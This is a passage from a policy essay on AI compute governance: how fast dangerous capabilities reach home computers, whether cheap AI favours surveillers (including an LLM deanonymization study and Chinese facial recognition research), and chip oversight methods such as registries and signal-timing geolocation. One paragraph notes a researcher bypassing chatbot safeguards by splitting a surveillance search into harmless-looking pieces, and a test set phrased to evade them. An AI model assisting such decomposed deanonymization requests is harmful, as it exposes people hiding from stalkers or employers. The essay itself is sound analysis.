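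Some new methods also help more in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If that pattern continues in much larger runs, which nobody has tested directly, the eight-chip group would wait longer than the table suggests.

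AI could shorten the time dangerous capabilities stay on large computers by helping researchers find more efficient methods, but so far this is hard to see in the public record. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examines long series of improvements to algorithms, including two to which language models contributed, and finds no appreciable acceleration overall. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, considers this somewhat puzzling, given several reports of AI breaking records on individual problems.

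### When somebody publishes the model

If a developer publishes a model, a group needs only enough computing power to run it, not to train it. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations for an answer of 10,000 tokens. The consumer chip in the example could do that in about 20 seconds if it could hold the model. If training the model had taken 10²⁶ operations, that would be fifty billion times as many as the answer needed.

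The wait then depends mainly on when somebody publishes a capable enough model. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. That was up from the three months it reported in October 2025. The lag also varies by task. It was four to seven months in the British AI Security Institute's tests of cyberattacks, and about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly included in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

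The real lag may be longer, because developers can prepare their models for tests that everyone can see. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch AI's figure of four months would give a lag of nearly eight. The correction is uncertain too, since some testers ran the open models through outside hosting companies, which may have worsened the models' performance.

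These figures measure how long open models take to match earlier closed models, not how far they are behind the current frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares the two measures. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. The nine-point gap matters to a company choosing the best available assistant, but the 3.4-month lag matters more for a fixed dangerous capability, because the earlier closed model might already have had it.

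On one test related to biological weapons, an open model nearly matched OpenAI's leading closed model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that in OpenAI's own assessment before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models on the test, open and closed, were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. However, like the virology benchmarks that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, this test measured knowledge, not laboratory skill.

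### From published to usable at home

Even after a developer publishes a model, few people may have a computer that can run it. According to the investor Tunguz, Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even heavily compressed, to half a byte each, they would fill 1,400 gigabytes, which is the memory of about 18 H100 chips. A basement computer with eight chips would not be enough, even if they were H100s. Someone could keep part of the model on slower storage, but would then wait much longer for each answer.

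*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from people with plenty of computing power and expertise. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops large open models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the amount of memory these models need supports it. A group could rent the chips, but customer identification might then catch people whom a register of chip owners would miss.

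The smaller models that run on home computers have also improved quickly. In 2025 Somala and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a single gaming chip trailed the frontier by six months to a year. Zhang repeats this estimate but applies it to open models in general. RedMonk (2026), a firm of technology analysts, reports that on a set of school mathematics problems, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters got 15% right in July 2023, and a Granite model with 8 billion got 93% in May 2026. Developers have had years to prepare for these problems, which are now too easy to distinguish good models from one another, but the improvement between models of nearly the same size is still large.

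Somala and Emberson's estimate is shorter than Toner's couple of years and much shorter than Buterin's five. They may have had different kinds of capability in mind, since a small model can match an older large one on tests long before it can do everything the large one could, particularly long tasks that need wide knowledge. Nobody knows whether helping with an attack is more like passing the tests or doing those long tasks.

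### Training over the internet

People who cannot get a suitable published model might pool their chips to train one. In a data centre, the chips exchange data constantly over connections thousands of times faster than home broadband. Newer training methods need much less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before sending the others a compressed summary of what has changed. The sites then average the results.

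*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two uses of these methods that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, a developer connects several clusters, while in decentralised training, many people in a community contribute their machines. Decentralised training could give a community a model that no large company had built, which would answer one criticism of the case for spreading computing power. Distributed training may matter more to a regulator who relies on finding large clusters.

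According to Rahman, the largest published run of this kind by May 2026 trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. It took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/200 of the Californian threshold and nearly twice what the 1,000 consumer chips in the example could do in a month. The model was about as good as Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. So by 2026, training over the internet could produce a useful model, but one about three years behind.

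Rahman argues that a wealthy developer could train models above every current threshold on scattered hardware. That conclusion extrapolates a long way from experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion parameters, and averaging the copies becomes less efficient as their number grows. The project would also need more chips than training the same model in an ordinary data centre, so inspections, whistleblowers and a chip register could help expose it. For now, training on scattered hardware looks more like a way for a rich organisation to avoid oversight than a way for eight people to build a dangerous model.

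The proposed remedies would nevertheless extend oversight to smaller computers. The strictest plan Rahman discusses, by Scher and colleagues, would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman would also count memory, so that owners could not stay under the limit by using slower chips with plenty of memory. Both rules could cover a university laboratory or a small company, though not the nurse's desktop. *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper on enforcing such rules that was introduced in *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to regulate. The computing needed for a fixed capability eventually falls below that point, and better enforcement can only delay this.

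### What large computers still do better

A large company can do more with a model than a small group can with the same model, because the company can run thousands of copies at once, let each work for longer, and keep the best of many attempts. Google's chips, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, can do the work of tens of millions of the consumer chips in the example. Many recent models also give better answers when they use more computing for each one, so a small group may get worse results from the same model.

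If computing for inference remains scarce, those who own a lot of it could keep their advantage, because they can use AI in ways that others cannot afford. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

How much this protects the public depends on the attack. MIRI's analyst argues that inference costs hardly matter for catastrophic misuse, because most single tasks are cheap. In one study, using language models to develop a working cyberattack cost about $24 per success. The critic accepts that cost would not matter if dangerous tasks were as cheap as most of what models do today, but thinks it does matter for work at the limit of what models can do. An attacker may need a data centre to have a model explore thousands of possible designs, but does not need one to get good answers to fifty questions.

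The cost of inference also falls over time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by 5 to 10 times a year, even after allowing for newer models that write longer answers. Part of that fall comes from competition between companies, so the cost of computing has fallen more slowly than the price. But the advantage of large holders of computing power at any fixed task still shrinks, though they can still do more work in total.

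Defenders could use that larger capacity too. Toner mentions an argument that the frontier is what matters, because people with the best models can defend everyone against attackers with older ones. She thinks this will work to some extent in some cases. A company with millions of chips could search far more software for flaws than a small group could attack, but the chips would help it less with making vaccines.

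### What would settle the question

Most of these estimates use general tests of ability, but the dispute is about particular dangerous abilities. Researchers could measure those more directly by choosing a level of danger in advance, such as the point at which a model clearly improves a novice's results in a controlled laboratory trial. Every few months, they would look for the smallest training run that had produced a model at that level and the cheapest computer that could run one. The tests should be private so that developers could not prepare for them, and the researchers would have to remove the safeguards from open models first, as an attacker would.

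Each model would need several trials with different amounts of inference. If a model on a gaming chip reached the dangerous level after running overnight, large holders of computing power would have little advantage on that task, but they would have a real one if the model never reached it, however long it ran. The researchers would also have to specify what kind of attacker they had in mind. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including skill, money and time, before testing begins. In the formula, this amounts to stating the chosen value of C₁ instead of referring to "a small group".

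The higher rates in the table can be tested sooner, using two forecasts made in 2025 about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. MIRI's analyst expected that by 29 September 2026 somebody would match the model's score with 20 times less computing, and the critic expected about 13 times less. These forecasts can be compared with the models released since then, as long as the comparison uses the same version of the index.

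If dangerous capabilities continue to require a data centre for ten years or more, governments could monitor large computers and leave homes alone for at least that long. If they require one for only a year or two, monitoring would gain time to prepare defences, as Toner proposes. The evidence suggests one or two years once a developer has published a capable model, and between two and ten years if nobody does. The decision to publish may therefore matter more than who owns the chips.

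## Whether cheap AI helps the watchers or the watched

Once a developer publishes a model, a nurse can download it, and so can her hospital, her neighbour and the police. Supporters of spreading computing power hope this will put people on more equal terms with whoever watches them. But the same model may be more useful to an organisation with records on millions of people than to a person whose records are mostly about herself.

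### From a camera to an arrest

Surveillance takes four steps: collecting information, linking it to a person, interpreting it, and acting on it. Suppose the hospital wants to know who has been talking about its false bills. It collects posts from a nurses' forum, links an anonymous account to an employee, concludes from her posts that she may go to the authorities, and dismisses her. If any step fails, she probably keeps her job.

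Large-scale surveillance used to be limited by how much of the collected data people could interpret. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) draws on his work for the *Guardian* on Edward Snowden's leaks to describe how the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected far more than it could analyse. When the agency had to justify the programme to Congress, it could show only that the system had helped catch a single $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. London is also full of cameras, but hardly anyone watches the footage. Ball argues that language models have removed this limit, so that only policy and budgets now prevent the surveillance of everyone.

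AI affects the other steps unevenly. Phones, cameras and shops already collected a lot of data without AI, although people now also type their worries into AI assistants. AI has made linking this data much cheaper. How much it helps a watcher act on the data depends on the action, since software can raise a price by itself but the police still have to send someone to make an arrest.

### What it costs to read everybody's messages

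Suppose a government wants a model to read 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 English words, for each of 100 million people. That is enough for most people's messages and searches, though not for everything they say aloud. The total is a trillion tokens a day, which at $0.10 per million tokens costs $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year.

| Price per million tokens | Cost per year | Cost per person per year |
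|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $36.5 million | $0.37 |
| $1 | $365 million | $3.65 |
| $10 | $3.65 billion | $36.50 |

Ten cents per million tokens is a realistic price for a small model. The member of r/LocalLLaMA who compared home electricity with hosted models, no later than January 2025, used a price of about five cents for the cheapest provider. If prices for a given level of ability have kept falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found, ten cents buys a much better model in late 2026 than it did then. Even the highest cost in the table is about a quarter of the $140 per person that Bostrom imagined for his freedom tags.

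In 1989, the East German Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 people in a country of some 16 million, as well as roughly 180,000 informants. At the same ratio, a country of 100 million would need about 550,000 employees. If each cost $50,000 a year, the wage bill would be around $28 billion, more than 700 times the $36.5 million in the top row. This comparison overstates the model's cost advantage, because the $36.5 million covers only reading, while Stasi employees also followed people, planted microphones, recruited informants and made arrests.

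Reading text doesn't take many chips either. A model with 10 billion parameters does about 20 billion operations per token, so reading a trillion tokens a day takes 2 × 10²² operations. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, fewer than 600 of them could do the work, which is below the 760 that trigger the new US rule on rented computing. A register of large computers might still expose a government that was preparing to analyse video from millions of cameras, but the computers needed for text would be too small to stand out.

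Automated surveillance still needs some human labour because the model makes mistakes. If it monitored 100 million people and wrongly flagged one in a thousand each day, it would produce 100,000 false alarms daily. Spending an hour checking each one would take 12,500 officers working eight-hour shifts. A government that cares about punishing the right people would therefore still have a large wage bill, while one that doesn't could skip the checks. Scanning many people also need not lead to many arrests. Zalnieriute's *Power and Protest* reports that South Wales Police scanned more than 50,000 faces at mass gatherings between January and August 2019 and identified nine people for arrest.

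### Putting a name to an anonymous account

The nurse might hope to stay safe by writing under a false name. This used to work for most people, because identifying them would have taken an investigator hours and nobody thought them worth the trouble. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do the investigator's work.

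The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each person and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

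A second experiment worked in the other direction, from 987 named LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model summarised each account's posts, and another turned the summaries into lists of numbers so that similar people ended up close together. For each LinkedIn profile, a reasoning model picked the likeliest of the 100 nearest accounts or returned no match. A stronger model then checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. At a confidence threshold where 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45% of the matching accounts. An older method, which researchers had used to identify anonymous Netflix customers from their film ratings, found 0.1%.

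Most of the improvement came from reasoning. Without that stage, the system found only 4.4% of the accounts at the same accuracy. So cheaper interpretation also makes linking accounts cheaper, because a model can detect that two accounts both mention a small town, an unusual job and a dislike of the same software. Lermen and colleagues think a skilled investigator would spot the same clues, but the model makes it affordable to search everybody's posts for them.

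These success rates would probably be lower for people who are trying hard to hide, since people who link their accounts to their real names are not. The same researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and more specialised ones, then tried to match the halves using only film reviews. When they required 90% of the answers to be right, they matched only 8.5% of users. People who wrote more were much easier to find, and the rate rose from 3% for those who had mentioned one film in both places to 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

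Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real attacks even if the success rate doesn't. But everyone they searched for in these experiments had an account in the pool. The hospital doesn't know whether its whistleblower posts anywhere. The share of matches that are wrong will grow with the number of staff who have no account to find, so the hospital might dismiss someone who has never visited the forum.

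They also tested the agent on real interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published with parts redacted to protect the scientists' identities. Of the 33 who described their past research, the researchers judged that the agent had identified nine, and it gave two more names that seemed wrong. Nobody could confirm the matches with certainty. The agent did this with a few dollars' worth of searching.

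### Systems already in use

The New York Police Department (NYPD) built its Domain Awareness System with Microsoft and unveiled it in 2012. It combines video from thousands of cameras with licence-plate readings, emergency calls and police records, and officers can search it from their phones. When a plate reader records a car crossing a bridge, the system can link that reading to the owner's warrants and earlier journeys. The department had therefore solved much of the problem of linking data on vehicles and police records before modern language models existed. The department has also used facial recognition, including on Black Lives Matter protesters in 2020, according to *Nervous about Trump’s protest surveillance?* (Park, 2025), published by a group that campaigns against surveillance.

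US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) buys much of its analysis from companies. The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) reports that ICE uses Palantir software to track and round up immigrants. In April 2025 the agency gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help officials choose whom to deport and follow each case to the end. Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* adds that agents scan faces in the field with an app and obtain health records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Someone who gave Medicaid her details to see a doctor may therefore have helped ICE find her, a severe form of function creep.

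An agency can rent this kind of analysis from a cloud provider or contractor without owning a data centre. Sam Biddle, a reporter at The Intercept, says that abilities once associated with the NSA are now for sale, and that a buyer need only be "a contractor in Virginia". Unlike other customers, ICE has access to government records and the authority to detain people. There is a separate dispute over whether agencies may lawfully buy personal data they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

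The AI Now Institute wants to ban setting individual prices from personal data. This practice takes the same four steps, and the last is to show the customer a higher price or withhold a discount. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published early findings on firms that advise retailers about pricing. These firms had at least 250 clients and could use a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. The findings described what the firms could do but did not measure how much more anyone paid. Individual pricing is the easiest kind of surveillance to automate completely, because no person has to approve the action.

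### Protest in China

A surveillance system can be in use for years without achieving much, so evidence of its effects matters more than evidence that it exists. The best evidence on political control comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' purchases of facial recognition. The purchase records came from a database of nearly three million public contracts.

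Police in China bought more facial recognition systems after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest, a large rise by local standards, led to an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases the next quarter. The police might have expected trouble and planned to buy the systems anyway, so the economists also looked only at unrest that followed from the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in the country, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city join in, but it is unrelated to the police's plans. This estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

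They used the weather again to test whether the purchases worked. Weather that usually brought people onto the streets had about a quarter less effect where police had one standard deviation more facial recognition. The same increase in both facial recognition and cameras halved the effect, while cameras alone made no clear difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce unrest significantly, which makes it less likely that better governance in places with more AI explains the result.

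The figure of a quarter is less certain than the finding about purchases. It was only weakly significant in two of the four versions of the calculation, and the police chose where to buy the systems, so other differences between places might explain part of the figure. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer paper for a conference in August 2026, has similar findings. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests. Cameras by themselves had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests, but protests were rarer within 200 metres of the most heavily watched places and may have moved a few streets away. These associations could have other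 causes.

Both results fit the four steps. A camera only collects footage, and protesters can avoid it by walking around the corner. Once software can put names to faces, the police can visit the organisers before anything happens. Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests* relays a report that police in Moscow already use facial recognition to arrest people who might be on their way to a demonstration.

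The Chinese purchases also improved the technology. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company was producing about ten more software products, a 49% increase, many of them for commercial customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. After buying facial recognition, local police hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This somewhat supports Buterin's fear that AI will reduce the number of people a ruler needs, although the study did not test whether any of those people would have refused an order.

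### Questions that people stop asking

Fear of being watched can deter people from doing lawful things, even if they never meet a police officer. Researchers call this a chilling effect. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for one in the traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb", before and after the Snowden revelations of June 2013. Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million. Penney reports a drop of 19.5%, although his averages give 19%.

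Wikipedia might just have been losing readers, so Penney also fitted a trend to the months on each side of the revelations. This suggested an immediate fall of more than 30%, but two unusual months strongly influenced the estimate. He cites other research that is less alarming. In a study of Bing searches and use of the anonymous browser Tor, people changed their behaviour after the revelations but soon returned to their old habits. An experiment on embarrassing disclosures found little chilling effect.

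The NSA's surveillance began before June 2013 but became widely known only that month. Surveillance has no chilling effect if nobody suspects it, and even a system that works badly can frighten people who believe it works. As the cost of reading everybody's messages falls, people have more reason to believe they are being watched.

Experiments can isolate the effect of believing that one is watched. In November 2023, for *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where the government has repeatedly intercepted internet traffic. He randomly reminded some that the government might have access to what they did online, told others that encryption kept their answers confidential, and told the rest neither. The reminder reduced the response rate to sensitive political questions by 3.3 percentage points. The drop was about 6 points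 among people who followed foreign media and about 1 point among the others.

The three-point effect of one paragraph of text is small, but everyone surveyed already lived under surveillance, and the experiment could not measure how much they held back beforehand. The promise of encryption had no detectable effect. That is a problem for anyone who hopes private AI will make people speak freely, because the nurse has to believe her desktop is private before its privacy changes what she asks. She may well trust a machine she runs herself more than a promise in a stranger's survey, but Karpa did not test that.

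Even experts writing in public may adjust their language. *Science under Threat?* (2026) examines American economists after the government began screening research for flagged words in 2025. Economists at universities that depended heavily on federal money used the words less in sensitive contexts than those at other universities, even in papers that acknowledged no federal funding. The difference was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant when economists were classified only by their own university, not also by their co-authors'. Screening for words is crude, and computers could do it decades ago. A language model could also catch people who had learned to avoid the words.

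People may hold back even when nobody threatens to punish them. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) cites the German constitutional court's view that simply not knowing how others will use their data may be enough. Where punishment is likely, people may either object openly or keep completely quiet. In the mathematical model in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), when the authorities see everything, that choice depends on how bold a person is and no longer on how much she wants to object.

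### If both sides had the same computers

Computing power makes information more useful, so giving both sides equal amounts favors the side with more information. Neither side gains much unless it can act on the results. If the nurse had as much computing power as her hospital, the hospital would still have her personnel file, her log-ins and whatever it had bought from data brokers, and it could still dismiss her. She would have a few suspicious bills and no power over the managers.

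The watcher's advantage also grows with time. The nurse can start using a local model today to remove identifying details from her posts, but she can't edit other people's copies of what she posted ten years ago. Those copies become more revealing as models improve, and someone looking for her needs only a few slips to find her.

Encryption is the main exception. An ordinary phone can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second, and as far as anyone knows, no data centre could recover the text without the key, even with a million times more computing power than the phone. But encryption doesn't hide what people publish or keep messages secret from someone in the conversation. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that spend months building a believable history and then join activists' encrypted groups. Human informants have long infiltrated groups, but each one took a person's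 time, as the Stasi's payroll showed.

Software can also warn people about what they are revealing. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) reports on designs that show Reddit users an AI estimate of how identifiable a post would make them. Participants described what a fictional user would do next, and in 80 cases she rewrote the parts that the tool had flagged. In other stories she posted nothing or left Reddit. A tool like this could protect the nurse from the hospital, but it could also give the hospital what it wanted by leading her to say less.

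The watched do better when they examine institutions than when they try to hide from them. In one of the two Chinese studies, Beraja and colleagues searched government contracts to learn how the police were buying AI, and trained a neural network to sort the companies' software by purpose. The other team mapped police cameras from street photographs. A small team with modest computing power could therefore see a good deal of what a powerful state was doing. But both teams relied on records they could access, and publishing the results gave protesters no way to stop the purchases.

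For now, cheap AI seems to help watchers more. Encryption is a strong defence for the watched, and examining public records is a promising method, but equal computing power would not give them the watchers' data or authority.

### If everyone can watch everyone

David Brin, a scientist and novelist, proposed giving the watched the data they lack. *The Transparent Society* (1998) describes two imaginary cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, anyone can look through any camera, including those in the police station, so citizens can check how officers treat a suspect and what they use the cameras for. Brin expected the cameras to come regardless of the law. He thought bans would mostly stop ordinary people from looking, because the rich and powerful would find ways to keep doing so.

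Cheap AI makes part of his proposal more practical. In 1998 no citizen could have watched a thousand hours of video from a police station, but a model could now search it for the moments when an officer used force. People already film the police with their phones. Brookings' *How technology is altering citizen protests* (2025) reports that protesters use digital tools to document what officers do, while officers use cameras, facial recognition and location data to track protesters.

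The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal information does not produce equal power. If a police officer demands to see your identity card, seeing his in return doesn't help much, because only he has the power to arrest. Transparency narrows the gap in power only when someone more powerful than the official, such as a judge, an employer or the voters, will act on what people reveal. The republican tests of non-domination lead to the same conclusion, since they require that people be able to control what an official does as well as see it.

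Universal openness can also hurt the weaker side directly. *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance* describes how police in Portland, Oregon, streamed protests live on Twitter and zoomed in on individual faces. The public got the same view as the police, as in Brin's second city, but so did employers who might sack a protester and militias who might attack one. The article argues that the police should blur peaceful protesters' faces before releasing such footage.

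Brin's case is strongest for people acting in an official role. A government could let the public see what officers do on duty, its procurement contracts and the log of who searched a police database, without exposing anyone's private life. This one-way transparency would give citizens some of the data they lack, and they could use it with only modest computers. However, it is less than Brin asked for, and it depends on the government keeping honest records.

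### New watchers at home and at work

A government could always afford an investigator to identify an anonymous critic, but a violent man looking for his former wife usually couldn't. When AI cuts the price from a detective's fee to a few dollars, the government can watch more people, while he gains an ability he didn't have before. Lermen and colleagues list a stalker searching for a victim's hidden account among the attackers they considered.

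Employers gain in the same way. At $1 to $4 per account, a hospital could try to identify the people behind 3,000 anonymous accounts on a nurses' forum for $3,000 to $12,000. It would misidentify some people, but it might not care, since it could find another reason to fire them.

Hosted models offer some protection here, because their providers can refuse such requests and notice customers who make many of them. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes a way to test the refusals, using 55 surveillance tasks phrased as an ordinary user might ask and 55 more worded to get around the chatbot's safeguards. But Lermen and colleagues note that an earlier researcher got past the safeguards by breaking the search into harmless-looking pieces, which a stalker with an open-weight model would not need to do.

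A nurse who runs AI on her own computer can keep her questions from a provider, but a stalker or an employer can use the same kind of computer to find what she has posted. A state that spies on its citizens is the greater danger to a dissident, while someone hiding from a violent relative may reasonably be more afraid of private individuals who can search cheaply. Supporters of wide access have thought much harder about the dissident than about the person in hiding.

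### Measuring who gains

Researchers could test whether cheap AI helps searchers more than people trying to hide by recruiting volunteers who agree to be identified. The volunteers would keep anonymous accounts for several months, and half would get a local model to help them hide. Teams of searchers would then try to identify them using different amounts of computing power and different data. One team would have only public posts, for example, while another would also have the kind of records that data brokers sell. Other volunteers should have no account, to show how often the searchers accuse the wrong person. If extra computing power helped the searchers much less than extra data did, sharing out chips would do little for privacy, and restricting the data would do more.

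To measure chilling effects, researchers could randomly assign people to use the same AI assistant either on their own computer or on a company's server. If those with the local version asked many more questions about their health, their employers or the government, that would be strong evidence for the privacy argument. The software should report only the number of questions on each topic, because collecting the questions themselves would also discourage people from asking them.

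The effects on government are harder to test, but police forces will adopt language models at different times, so researchers could compare places that adopted them early with similar places that waited. They could count protests, mistaken arrests and upheld complaints against officers. They would also need to know whether journalists and defence lawyers in the same places had comparable tools and access to police records. If upheld complaints rose where journalists and lawyers had both, and protests did not fall, cheap AI would be helping the people being watched.

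## Whether computing can be overseen without watching its users

A government that oversees large computers will accumulate records, and people who are already watched too much may reasonably ask what those records will contain. Supporters of monitoring answer that officials can learn what they need to about the machines without seeing what anyone typed. This is truer of some methods than others. The least intrusive needs little more than a list of serial numbers, while the most intrusive would put a second processor beside every chip to monitor everything it does.

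### Counting chips

A chip registry records each advanced chip's serial number, owner and expected location. It shows a government which companies hold computing power, but not what they do with it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, create one. The paper acknowledges that including chips resold abroad would require help from foreign governments, which may not give it.

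Owners can lie, so somebody has to check the entries. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replicas, with the right labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for the missing servers, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors test whether the machines work and check the stickers for tampering.

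Another proposed check would not require inspectors to enter the data centre. Officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If an owner had secretly moved a tenth of its chips to another country, 30 requests would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Data centres already replace chips that fail, about 0.45% a year in a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, so the extra disruption would be small. Embassy staff would learn nothing from the chips about the people who had used them.

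### Identifying the largest customers

Many AI developers rent their chips, so a list of owners does not show who is using them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies identify their largest customers, record how much computing each one uses and, in some cases, cut them off.

Heim and colleagues think a cloud company could probably use its billing records and basic data about its hardware to tell a large training run from inference, and to estimate how many operations the run took. If a customer keeps 10,000 H100s busy for 30 days, with each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is about 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The cloud company could work this out without opening the customer's files.

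Without access to a customer's code and data, a cloud company cannot tell whether a model is being trained on poetry or on virology papers. Heim and colleagues say that such access is currently the only way to check what kind of data a customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test. Customer identification therefore protects privacy best when a job's danger comes from its size. A small biological model could also be dangerous, but the cloud company would have to look inside the job to recognise it.

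The proposal covers customers whose work costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so the nurse could rent a chip for an evening without anyone reporting her. A customer could avoid notice by splitting a large job among several cloud companies. The companies could counter this by pooling their records, but whoever held the pool would then know much more about who rents computers and when.

Under the US rule of November 2026 on rented computing, chip suppliers will also hold some information about data centres' customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects companies that supply advanced chips to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers, including who owns those customers. These suppliers are not public bodies and might find the information commercially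 useful. Companies must also report to BIS when they use the rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes. Officials who at first asked where a chip was going now also ask who rents it and sometimes what it is used for.

### Timing a signal

Because no signal can travel faster than light, officials can check where a chip is by timing a signal instead of visiting it. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows that the right chip answered. This is a form of attestation, a signed statement by a chip about what it is or what it is running.

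If the round trip takes t seconds and the signal moves at speed v, the chip can be at most

d = vt / 2

from the landmark. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. In optical fibre light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 km. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that landmarks in several places can narrow the area further, but treats these measurements as insufficient on their own.

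Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a chip often looks further away than it is. An official who allows for these delays gives smugglers some room. *5G CATS* (2026), a design that uses mobile phone base stations as landmarks, calculates how much. If the fastest honest reply takes T₀ and the official accepts any reply within T, a smuggler with a fast fibre link that carries signals at speed v can hide a chip up to v(T − T₀)/2 further away. With four milliseconds of tolerance, that distance is 400 km, enough to cross a border in many parts of the world. Tightening the limit causes more false alarms. The design would set it so that one honest reply in a thousand fails, but a false alarm does little harm because the official can measure again.

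Avellar and Grunewald estimate that such a system would cost under $1 million to develop and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. It would not find chips that are switched off in a warehouse or on a ship, because chips have to be running to reply. It would also fail if smugglers took control of a landmark.

Nvidia has already put a version of chip tracking into use. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the company will require some overseas cloud providers to run its tool, Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 chips and checks their location and identity for Commerce Department audits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had estimated that tracking by signal delay would take two to four years, so this part of the technology has arrived early, at least for customers who cooperate. But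 EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the tool also uses telemetry, the data that servers report about themselves. Customers would need a list of those data to judge how much Nvidia learns.

Location checks on chips can be harmless to ordinary people only if they leave out consumer chips. The location of the chip in a nurse's home desktop is her home address, and a record of its replies to the checks would show when she was using the computer. A data centre chip's location reveals almost nothing about any individual.

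### Proving how a model was trained

Officials can know where chips are without knowing whether their owner is breaking a rule about training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model parameters held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run detailed enough to show how the run produced those parameters. Officials would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could train a model on unrecorded ones.

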